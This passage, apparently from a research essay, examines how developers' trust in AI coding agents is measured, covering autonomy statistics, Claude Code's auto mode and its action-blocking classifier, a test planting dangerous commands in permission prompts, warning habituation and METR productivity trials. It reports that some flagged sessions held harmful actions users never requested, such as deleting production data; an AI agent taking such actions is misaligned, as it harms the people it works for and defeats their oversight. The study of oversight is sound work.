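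The evidence is thin, however. Claude classified each task's difficulty and whether it succeeded. The published figure gives a doubling in the success rate but not the starting rate, and a doubling from 10 to 20 percent would justify much less reliance than one from 40 to 80. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while interventions are averaged per session. In the study, fewer interventions inside the company count as progress, while more interruptions by its customers count as attentive supervision. Both readings may be correct, since the first concerns improving models and the second concerns different users, so the number of interventions alone doesn't show whether oversight is good.

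Anthropic infers from the internal figures and from how long the agent runs that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model, so Anthropic argues that growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed alongside better models.

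The research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic itself gives two reasons why this estimate is not directly comparable with the 45-minute figure, so the gap between them does not show that users are holding the agent back. First, METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human would need, while the 45-minute figure measures how long the agent runs. A five-hour job that the agent finishes in 20 minutes counts as a 20-minute turn. Second, METR tested the model without human interaction or real consequences, whereas in practice Claude often stops to ask a question.

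A 50 percent success rate is a convenient level for measuring a model, but half of the five-hour tasks a developer delegated at that rate would fail. A developer who won't delegate such tasks unchecked is therefore not under-relying on the model.

Run time is also a poor measure of autonomy for more mundane reasons. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), a software analytics vendor's analysis of Claude Code records, describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. In those records, the longest turns did lengthen sharply for a while after the release of Opus 4.7, so new models can produce a jump. In Anthropic's data, the longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. The company suspects this was partly because the user base doubled and holiday hobby projects ended, neither of which concerns trust.

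Some users very likely supervise more than they need to. Showing this would require a set of tasks that users supervised closely but that would have turned out just as well unsupervised.

### Long-standing users of the chat product

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report in the company's Economic Index series on how people use Claude, examines experience in a different product, the chat service Claude.ai. In a sample of conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, it compares people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

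The long-standing users were much less likely to make directive requests, which hand a task to Claude with little further discussion, and more likely to work with it over several rounds. The share of their conversations about work was also 7 percentage points higher. For each additional year since sign-up, the schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year.

Their conversations succeeded more often as well. Anthropic estimated the difference in three steps, with a regression of the form

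success = *a* + *b* × (long-standing user) + task + other controls + remainder

Success is 1 or 0 for each conversation, so *b* is the difference in success rates between long-standing users and the rest.

| What the regression holds constant | Advantage of long-standing users |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 5 points |
| The task | about 3 points |
| The task, the model, the kind of use and the country | about 4 points |

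Holding the task constant means comparing people only with others who asked for the same narrowly defined thing, such as a financial valuation of a company. This can shrink the difference in success rates between newcomers and long-standing users. Suppose newcomers succeed 80 percent of the time at one task and 60 percent at another, and long-standing users do 3 points better at each. If newcomers divide their conversations equally between the two tasks, they succeed 70 percent of the time overall. If long-standing users do the first task in 60 percent of their conversations, they succeed 75 percent of the time overall. Of that 5-point difference, 2 points come from the choice of task.

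Those 2 points may be as relevant to calibration as the other 3. The regression removes them as a distortion, but a well-calibrated user would choose tasks at which Claude tends to succeed. Prompts that require more schooling are evidently not always harder for Claude. The pattern could also arise without any judgement about the tool, because people who use Claude at work bring it whatever tasks their job requires.

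The measure of success is weak because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so a persuasive answer with a hidden mistake could easily pass. Long-standing users may also write clearer requests, which make it easier for Claude to tell whether an answer fits. Even a perfect measure of success would not show what people did with the failed answers. A user who believes every answer when only 75 percent are good is poorly calibrated despite the high success rate.

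Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but acknowledges the main alternative, that less successful users leave. The study can't include anyone who signed up a year earlier and has since left. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed in 80 percent of their conversations and the other half in 50 percent, for an average of 65. If 42 percent of the less successful half leave within six months and nobody else does, the average among those who remain rises to 69, even if nobody has learned anything. That 4-point advantage is as large as the one in the study with full controls. Controlling for task or country doesn't rule out this explanation, because the people who left and the people who stayed could have come from the same countries and had the same tasks. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the beginning.

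### Opposite trends in delegation

More experienced users delegated more in Claude Code, where they more often let the agent act without asking, but less on Claude.ai. A researcher who had only one of these sets of records might report that trust grows or shrinks with experience, depending on which set it was.

Differences between the products may explain much of the contradiction. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared how much Claude decided for itself when it produced the same kind of output in different products. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork (a product for longer office tasks) for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points on a five-point scale, and about two thirds of it arose because people delegated more of the same work in Claude Code. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds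 of discussion in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. A gap remained between sessions that used the same family of models, so the product probably matters more than the model.

People can also move work between Claude.ai and Claude Code. Anthropic reports that coding tasks were migrating from Claude.ai to its more automated products. A developer who used to ask for whole programs in chat might now give those jobs to Claude Code and use chat only for questions that need discussion. Their chat records would then show less delegation and their Claude Code records more, though their trust in Claude might be unchanged.

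The success figures from Claude.ai raise a deeper problem with treating delegation as a sign of trust, because the users who did better there delegated less. If working through several rounds improves the result, users who have learned to get good work out of Claude will make fewer directive requests, and a measure based on delegation would count their skill as distrust.

More recent data come from a pilot programme in which Anthropic let three outside research groups analyse usage records from April and May 2026. One group, a Stanford University laboratory, found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Yet people stayed in charge of the work in just under three-quarters of conversations, with Claude in a supporting role, and they reworked its output more often than they used it unchanged. The findings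 are not broken down by experience, but they suggest that a task's importance and how much of it a person hands over are separate matters, which a single delegation score would combine.

### How delegation widened among Anthropic's engineers

In *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) asked employees why they delegated the tasks they did. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

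Engineers delegated work that was boring, easy to check or harmless if wrong, as well as simple tasks outside their own field and self-contained parts of a project. One engineer seldom used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Engineers kept design work and strategic decisions for themselves, especially where the answer depended on taste or on knowing the organisation. Many said this boundary was shifting, and the transcripts also show it shifting.

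| Measure of Claude Code use | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that implement new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Transcripts that design or plan code | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| Average task complexity (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |

Design and planning grew fastest, though it was the work engineers most wanted to keep for themselves. Anthropic suggests that Claude had become better at complex tasks, or that teams had changed what they used Claude Code for. The first two rows are shares of all transcripts, so they don't show whether the total amount of that work increased.

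Many engineers said that as their trust in Claude grew, they moved from simple questions to complex tasks. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for routes they mostly knew, and finally for the daily commute, where they now "just trust that it considered all options". By this account, the engineer no longer checks the directions against their own knowledge on the route where they could best judge them. This resembles the last stage in the field study that Lee and See cite, where trust rests on faith.

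Most of the engineers had not gone that far. On average they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier by their own recollection, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it. They described checking its output, particularly where mistakes would have serious consequences. The respondents were not anonymous and worked for the company that sells Claude, which would tend to make their answers more favorable to Claude, so the low figure for full delegation is more believable. The figure is also imprecise, because the lowest band includes people who could delegate nothing, and respondents differed over whether "fully" allowed a light check. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* also used 20-point bands for forecasts of the following year, so it could register only large changes.

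Some engineers preferred to use Claude for familiar tasks, where they could verify what it did. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only an experienced person would have recognised. More hours with Claude might not have helped someone who lacked the professional knowledge to see the flaw.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines users' knowledge of their tasks in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated how well each user appeared to understand the task, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed could therefore be rated an expert when automating a set of accounts. Claude Code took about 5 actions per prompt in typical novice sessions and about 12 in expert sessions.

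Most of that gap reflects differences in what the two groups were doing. More knowledgeable users still delegated longer stretches of work when the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family were held constant. Each step up the five-point scale went with 9 percent more actions, which compounds to about 41 percent over four steps, compared with 140 percent in the raw figures.

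The study also measures success better than the chat data does. A session counted as a verified success only if Claude judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests or code committed to the project. Novice sessions met this standard 15 percent of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher met it 28 to 33 percent of the time. When something went wrong, novices reached a verified success in 4 percent of cases and experts in 15 percent.

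Among people who knew the subject, longer delegation went with better results. This is consistent with warranted reliance, but code that passes tests can still have faults, and nobody knows how the same people would have done without the agent. The expertise rating also partly reflects how the session went, because it is based in part on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. The study supports the value of knowing the subject, but it doesn't show whether experience with Claude Code helps, because it did not compare users by how long they had used it.

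### When working without prompts became the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July. In this mode, an automated classifier checks each action before it runs. It is meant to block anything destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and to let the rest proceed without a permission prompt. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In October, the company said it would extend the default to most other Claude apps on those plans.

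It gave safety as a reason as well as convenience, since users approved 97 percent of prompts and, in a test, missed most of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught.

Before August, developers had to change a setting to work without prompts, but now that is the default for most of them. Suppose 30 percent of users want no prompts, 20 percent want them, and the other half keep the default. Then 30 percent would work without prompts under the old default and 80 percent under the new one. Apparent trust in the logs would rise sharply, although no user's opinion had changed. The curve by experience would also change, because newcomers would start without prompts in their first session and could hardly grant more later.

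Auto mode did not become the default for everyone at once, which makes records from the autumn of 2026 especially hard to interpret. Users who had pinned a default kept it, and some who had chosen another mode were asked once whether they wanted to switch. Auto mode remained optional at first for large organisations and for people using Claude through other companies' cloud services. A difference between two groups of users could therefore reflect which plan their employer had bought.

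Working without approval prompts also means something different now. Anthropic collected the data for its February study before auto mode was released, when a user on full auto-approve relied on the agent alone. A user in auto mode also relies on a classifier that can block the agent's actions, and Claude Code returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Someone might distrust the agent and still be comfortable using auto mode, so the 20 and 40 percent figures cannot serve as a baseline for anything measured after August.

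Even under the old default, the setting did not reliably show what people had agreed to. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were skipping the checks out of fatigue with the prompts. Their choice to skip the checks would have looked like trust in a usage log.

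Under the new default, the developers who make a visible choice are those who turn the prompts back on. That choice does not clearly show distrust either, because Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems. A careful engineer might do so however much they trusted the agent.

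## An experiment with dangerous commands in permission prompts

A developer should refuse if an agent asks, unprompted, to wipe a company's customer database, and nobody has to inspect the finished code to know that. Researchers who plant such a request therefore know the right answer, which they can't get from usage records. Anthropic published the results of such an experiment in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The article also reports how users answer ordinary requests.

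### What the field data can show

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests that many people click through by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That weakens the inference a good deal. If one request in a hundred ought to be refused, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent, more than real users do. Users who refuse 3 percent might be catching the one bad request in every hundred along with two harmless ones, or refusing at random. In the earlier equation, 97 percent is the overall acceptance rate *a*, and the acceptance rate for faulty requests, *f*, remains unknown.

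Microsoft had the same worry in 2008. Windows Vista asked people to confirm any change to important settings, and Fathi, in *User Account Control*, reported that home users with administrator accounts approved 89 percent of these prompts, or 91 percent after an update. Fathi feared that they were answering out of habit. A laboratory study gave better evidence than the approval rate because it tested people's understanding. Only 13 percent of participants could explain in any detail why they were seeing a prompt, but with redesigned prompts, 83 percent could. So at least part of the problem was how Microsoft had written the prompts.

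By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written rules granting standing permissions, and that share was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. These figures may be percentages of all users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or percentages of the rule-writers, in which case about half did. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

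Standing permissions are stronger evidence of reliance than single approvals, because the developer gives up the chance to check the commands they cover, but they are not much better evidence of trust. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that many users write blanket rules for convenience. A developer who only wanted to stop confirming the same test script may not realise how much else the rule allows, and the rule stays in force even if their opinion of the agent changes.

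The rules also change the approval rate. Suppose a developer receives 100 requests and refuses 3, then writes a rule covering 50 of the requests they always approve. They now see 50 prompts and still refuse 3, so their approval rate drops from 97 to 94 percent even though they are just as careful. The published rate instead rose from 93 percent in March to 97 percent in August. People may have become less attentive, the agent may have made fewer objectionable requests, or the more demanding users may have stopped using prompts.

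Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, the only figure that shows them objecting often. They evidently don't agree to everything Claude proposes, but the figure doesn't show whether the plans they rejected were worse than the ones they accepted.

### One dangerous command for each tester

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

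Only 143 testers refused, or 13.6 percent. The other 910 approved, so the acceptance rate for faulty requests was

*f* = 910 / 1,053 = 86.4%

With this many testers, chance would move the figure by only about two percentage points either way. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so most of them were recognisably dangerous.

The gap of about 11 points between 86.4 percent and the 97 percent from the field does not show how much more likely people are to approve a safe request than a dangerous one, because the two rates come from different people doing different work, and the 97 percent covers all requests, including any bad ones. Measuring calibration requires the testers' own approval rate for ordinary prompts, which Anthropic does not report. If they approved 99 percent of those, they were slightly better than chance at telling dangerous commands from ordinary ones,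 but if they approved 86 percent, they were refusing at random, as Ben did.

The same gap in the data affects the most interesting result, that testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The table combines these results with two invented approval rates for ordinary requests.

| | Early in the session | After 50 or more prompts |
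|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests approved (reported) | 83% | 95% |
| Ordinary requests approved, if testers had some discernment (invented) | 99% | 99% |
| Difference | 16 points | 4 points |
| Ordinary requests approved, if testers refused at random (invented) | 83% | 95% |
| Difference | 0 points | 0 points |

The hypothetical approval rate of 99 percent is probably closer to the truth, because few people would refuse a sixth of all routine commands. If so, testers who had answered more prompts were worse at telling dangerous requests from safe ones. Whichever rate is right, over-reliance was more common among these testers, because they approved more of the dangerous requests.

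However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent come from different people. Anthropic does not report whether the command appeared at a random time. If it appeared after a fixed time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more people who had clicked quickly from the start, and some of the decline would come from that difference between testers.

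### How much the test resembles real work

The test environment held none of the testers' own code, so they had little to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31 percent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers may have behaved much as these developers would in a sandbox. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual, or keener to finish the coding tasks.

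Harmful approvals seem to happen in real projects. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting production data. The percentage applies only to flagged sessions, and a language model graded the harm. Some of the actions may also have run under a standing permission, without anyone seeing a prompt.

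Because each tester had only one trial, the experiment also cannot show whether about one tester in seven would refuse every dangerous command or every tester would refuse about one in seven. Either could produce the 13.6 percent refusal rate. In the first case, training might help by teaching the other six what to look for. In the second, everyone would already be able to recognise danger but would usually not be looking for it.

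Anthropic also had a reason to want a poor human score, since it was about to replace most prompts with the automated checker. Its article gives no examples of the planted commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. Anthropic could have lowered the score by making the testers' work dull or the commands cryptic, though there is no evidence that it did either.

Independent evidence points the same way but is less bleak. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and 7 went beyond them. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions and 40.3 percent of the excessive ones. Both rates come from the same people,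 which allows the comparison missing from Anthropic's results. The 54-point difference shows considerable discernment. However, the excessive actions were often mild. Eighty-eight percent of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. They also faced only 18 prompts, too few to tire anyone.

Another 35 of Yan's participants wrote their own rules beforehand for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting. Of the 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask each time and 10 gave blanket permission. When the assistant asked, participants still approved 67 percent of the excessive actions. Someone who keeps the prompts switched on looks distrustful in a usage log but may still approve most of the actions they should refuse.

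People do far better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players knew to look for threats, which made up about a third of the commands. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player missed one threat in three, but players missed only 11.7 percent of the obviously destructive ones. This suggests that Anthropic's testers mostly failed to look, though the two sets of commands may have differed in difficulty. Vigilance also led players to block safe commands, including one that clears out old build files, which they blocked 45 percent of the time. Thirty-five percent of players caught every threat, but only 21 percent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

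Real threats are much rarer than those in the game, so a developer who skims prompts may be taking a reasonable risk. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds. A developer who reads every prompt then spends about 2.8 hours reading for each dangerous command they meet. That is too much if the command would ruin a practice project, but very little if it would expose customers' data. The experiment shows that approving the planted command was a mistake, but it can't show that the testers should have read every prompt.

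### Habituation and earned trust

The decline over a session resembles habituation, a decreasing response to a repeated stimulus. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, the brain compares each new warning with a mental model of earlier ones and gives it less attention if they match. People don't choose to do this and may not notice it. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, in which people learn to repeat an act because it has brought them a good result. Their brain scans suggest that people sometimes don't register that a warning is new.

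If so, what people report about their own attention is unreliable. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, and 77 percent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A third admitted to having become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues suspect is an underestimate. (Wu and colleagues, as noted earlier, also found that approval without close review was common by developers' own account.)

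*Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which people answered the same pop-up many times before its text changed. Vance and colleagues report that only 14 percent noticed the change at once. The tasks were so different that the similarity to Anthropic's 13.6 percent is a coincidence, but people behaved similarly in both.

Vance and colleagues also followed 102 students for three working weeks as they installed and ranked phone apps from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students were told to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording sound at any time, and they had passed a quiz on the four. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, yet the share of forbidden permissions they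 refused fell from 87 percent to 64 percent.

Two results count against the explanation that students refused less often simply because they had learned that the store was safe. First, at the end they still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.03 out of 7, compared with 1.97 for the harmless ones. Second, the researchers had randomly assigned some students to warnings whose appearance kept changing, and those students' refusal rate fell only to 76 percent, while the rate among students with unchanging warnings fell to 55 percent. The apps were equally risky in both groups, so earned trust can't explain the difference of 21 percentage points. It could still explain part of the decline that both groups shared.

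Habituation and earned trust are hard to tell apart from approvals alone, because a developer with good reason to trust an agent will also stop reading its requests and approve the rare dangerous one. The two should respond differently when something changes, as the table shows.

| What changes | If habituation is the cause | If earned trust is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The developer takes a day off | Attention partly recovers | No change |
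| The prompt looks different but asks the same thing | Attention recovers | No change |
| A new, untested agent uses the same prompts | Little change | The developer checks more |
| The agent makes a serious mistake | Little lasting change | The developer checks more |
| Some types of command have a worse record | The developer checks them no more than others | The developer checks them more |

Vance and colleagues tested the effects of a break from warnings and of a change in the warnings' appearance, and both results favoured habituation as an explanation. After at least a day without warnings, the odds that a student would refuse a forbidden permission were about 2.2 times as high. That estimate is imprecise, but eye tracking and brain scans in a separate five-day experiment also showed partial recovery overnight.

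Anthropic's experiment varied none of these things. A tester who had answered 50 prompts had seen the same kind of box 50 times, but had also seen 50 commands do no apparent harm. Either the repetition or the lack of harm could have made them stop reading, and in practice both probably contribute. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times, and also stopped caring about prompts because similar permission requests kept appearing.

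Trust earned this way would be weakly justified anyway. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, 50 commands in a row would still all be harmless about 60 percent of the time. Such a run is good evidence that most commands are safe, which the tester presumably knew already, but it is poor evidence that the next command is safe.

The effect over months is less clear. Attention recovers between sessions, so an experienced developer may start the next morning above the 5 percent refusal rate seen late in a session. But the recovery is only partial, and the students' refusals kept falling over three weeks. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, 2017) concludes from a working week of measurements that single-session studies are a valid guide to longer-term habituation. Long-time users probably read prompts less carefully than newcomers,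 but Anthropic did not compare testers by how long they had used coding agents. Many long-time users have switched to auto-approve and no longer answer prompts.

### Why plans meet more objections than commands

A developer may see dozens or hundreds of permission prompts in a day but far fewer plans, and each plan reads differently. Habituation should therefore be weaker for plans. In an online experiment, *The Fog of Warnings* found that habituation to a frequent, harmless notification carried over to a security warning people had never seen. Another paper titled *The Fog of Warnings* found in further experiments that less habituation carries over when the warning looks different from the notification or requires a different response. By the same logic, clicking through a hundred commands should dull a developer's response to the next command more than to a plan written in prose.

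Plans are also easier to judge, because they describe the work in ordinary language that the developer can compare with what they wanted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show the command but not its effect on the files. Even a short, familiar-looking command may start a script whose contents the prompt doesn't display. Developers would learn little from reading such a prompt carefully, so they lose less by skipping it than it appears.

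Rejecting a plan is often a milder objection than refusing a command. *Choose a permission mode*, in Claude Code's documentation, lists several ways to approve a plan and one option to keep planning. If Anthropic counts that option as a rejection, many of the 39 percent are requests for revision from people who broadly liked the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treats drafting a plan with an agent as a form of oversight, in which the user and agent establish the goal. People who ask for a plan presumably intend to discuss it, whereas permission prompts appear whether or not anyone wants them.

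A plan also contains many decisions, and a single objection is enough to reject it. Suppose that developers object to 3 percent of individual decisions, the same share as for commands, and that a plan contains 16 independent decisions. The chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

The number 16 is chosen to fit, and real decisions are rarely independent. But the calculation shows that users could reject 13 times as many plans as commands without examining any one decision more closely.

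Closer examination does not always lead to better judgement either. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as a good plan does. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

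## Trials that compare developers' beliefs about AI help with measured results

Developers can also feel more confident without being more accurate when they judge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. The tools they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is only a historical result. The trial still matters because it compared the same developers' beliefs and results on the same work, which shows whether using a tool corrects a mistaken belief about it.

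### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

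The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours each. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log *F* + remainder

*T* is the time a task took, *F* is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI, and AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The change in time is *e*^*β* − 1. Including the forecast adjusts for task size. Without it, the slowdown would appear to be 34 percent, because the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat bigger.

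| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

Developers timed themselves. Where screen recordings were available, the slowdown was 24 percent by the developers' own figures and 25 percent by the length of the recordings, so errors in self-timing don't explain the result.

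Developers were free to ignore the AI, so anyone who used it only where it saved time would have been no slower when allowed to use it than when not. A slowdown therefore implies that they used AI on at least some tasks where it slowed them down, which is over-reliance if judged by speed alone.

### Why using the tool did not correct the belief

The developers' average estimate was wrong by 43 percentage points before the tasks and by 39 after the study. This small improvement may not be real, because the first figure comes from forecasts for individual tasks and the second from one overall estimate per person.

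Developers could soon see whether the code worked, but they did each task only once, so they could not compare how long it took with and without AI. Careful records would not have helped much, because each developer completed only about 15 tasks, a sixteenth of the total. If one developer's times varied as much as everyone's did, a confidence interval based on that person's tasks would be about four times as wide as the whole trial's on the logarithmic scale, running from roughly 36 percent less time to 120 percent more. To match the trial's precision, one developer would need about 246 tasks, or nearly 500 hours, with almost half of the tasks done without AI. By then the tool would probably have been replaced. This lack of clear feedback may be one reason the engineers whom Vella and Blincoe questioned six months apart hardly changed their opinion of their productivity.

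To test how using AI affects people's beliefs about it, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with an AI chatbot or alone, though the participants were from the general public and the tasks, such as simple sums, took under five minutes. Everyone then chose how to do further easy tasks. Those who had just used the chatbot chose it 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for the others, and were less inclined to agree that working alone would be faster. In a separate experiment, easy tasks had taken 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 without, so using the chatbot had moved people's beliefs further from the truth.

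Two tasks in one session is very little experience, and people may have stayed with the chatbot partly because they had just been using it. Yu and colleagues also found that, across easy and harder tasks, people predicted they would take 99 seconds working alone and took 93.7, but predicted 43.3 seconds with AI and took 86.2. The error seems to come from overlooking much of the time needed to write a request and read the answer.

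*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which participants underestimated their gains from GitHub Copilot. In general, people's estimates may follow the actual effect only loosely, so that they are too high when a tool is unhelpful and too low when it is very helpful.

### Hours with the tool and familiarity with the code

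Commenters in a forum discussion begun by wunan objected that many participants in the METR trial were using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor for the first time. Most of the developers had spent tens to hundreds of hours with language models, but only seven (44 percent) had used Cursor before. If inexperience caused the slowdown, those seven should have done better than the rest, but they slowed down by a similar amount. Excluding up to the first eight AI tasks each developer did also made little difference to the slowdown.

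Becker and colleagues also grouped tasks by how many hours the developer had already spent in Cursor. Up to 50 hours, more practice brought no clear benefit. Beyond 50 hours, AI appeared to make work about 25 percent faster, but only one developer had that much experience. After publication, a second developer said they had misreported their history and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including that developer's tasks in the over-50-hour group would reduce the estimated speedup to about zero.

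Two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. Practice could also appear to help because developers who rely on AI for long enough may become slower without it. All of these comparisons concern speed, and a developer with 100 hours of practice could be faster with the tool but still be as wrong as a beginner about how much it helps.

For the second half of the tasks, developers rated in advance how much experience they had with that kind of task and how much they would need to look things up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks for which they needed little documentation. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence because it comes from small subsets. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in saving or sharing code), thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another,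 who maintained a specialised part of a project, said "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

Professional experience therefore changes how much a developer should rely on an AI tool, because it raises the standard the tool has to beat. A newcomer and a maintainer might get equally good code from the same tool, but only the newcomer might save time by using it. To be well calibrated, the maintainer has to know how fast they work without the tool as well as how good the tool is.

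### Good judgement alongside a wrong average

The developers were wrong about whether AI saved time on average, but they had some idea of where it would help most. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time (roughly a third or more). The less time they expected to save, the more AI slowed them down. In Lee and See's terms, their beliefs were poorly calibrated overall but had some resolution. If they had used AI only on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, they might have lost no time.

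The developers were also fairly demanding about individual outputs. They accepted less than 44 percent of what Cursor generated, and 75 percent said they read every line of AI code they used. Reviewers on these projects set high standards, and the work submitted with AI looked similar in quality to the work without it.

A developer can be right every time they accept or reject code and still lose time, because asking for the code is a separate decision. Suppose that writing a request, waiting and checking the answer takes six minutes, and that good code saves ten. If 44 percent of the answers are good and the developer accepts all of those and no others, each request saves an average of 4.4 minutes but takes six, a net loss of 1.6 minutes. One participant spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw out all the changes and wrote the code by hand. A log of acceptances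 would include the good decision to reject the code but not the poor decision to use AI in the first place.

The trial provides limited evidence about trust because it measures developers' beliefs by how much time they expected AI to save, and uses completion time to judge whether their reliance on AI was warranted. Its results are not evidence that these developers would miss a security hole or approve a dangerous command.

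### Developers who would not work without AI

The 2025 result also came from one small group working on unusually mature projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run, and uses estimates from medicine and economics of how much results vary between trials. It estimates a 66 to 79 percent chance that the average effect was a slowdown, and finds that another trial could plausibly have measured anything from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. This variation casts less doubt on the finding that developers misjudged AI's effect, because METR asked them about their own tasks, not about AI coding in general.

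METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI allowed (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4 percent less time (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

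Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger. More developers than before were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so the trial was missing some of the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent told METR they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

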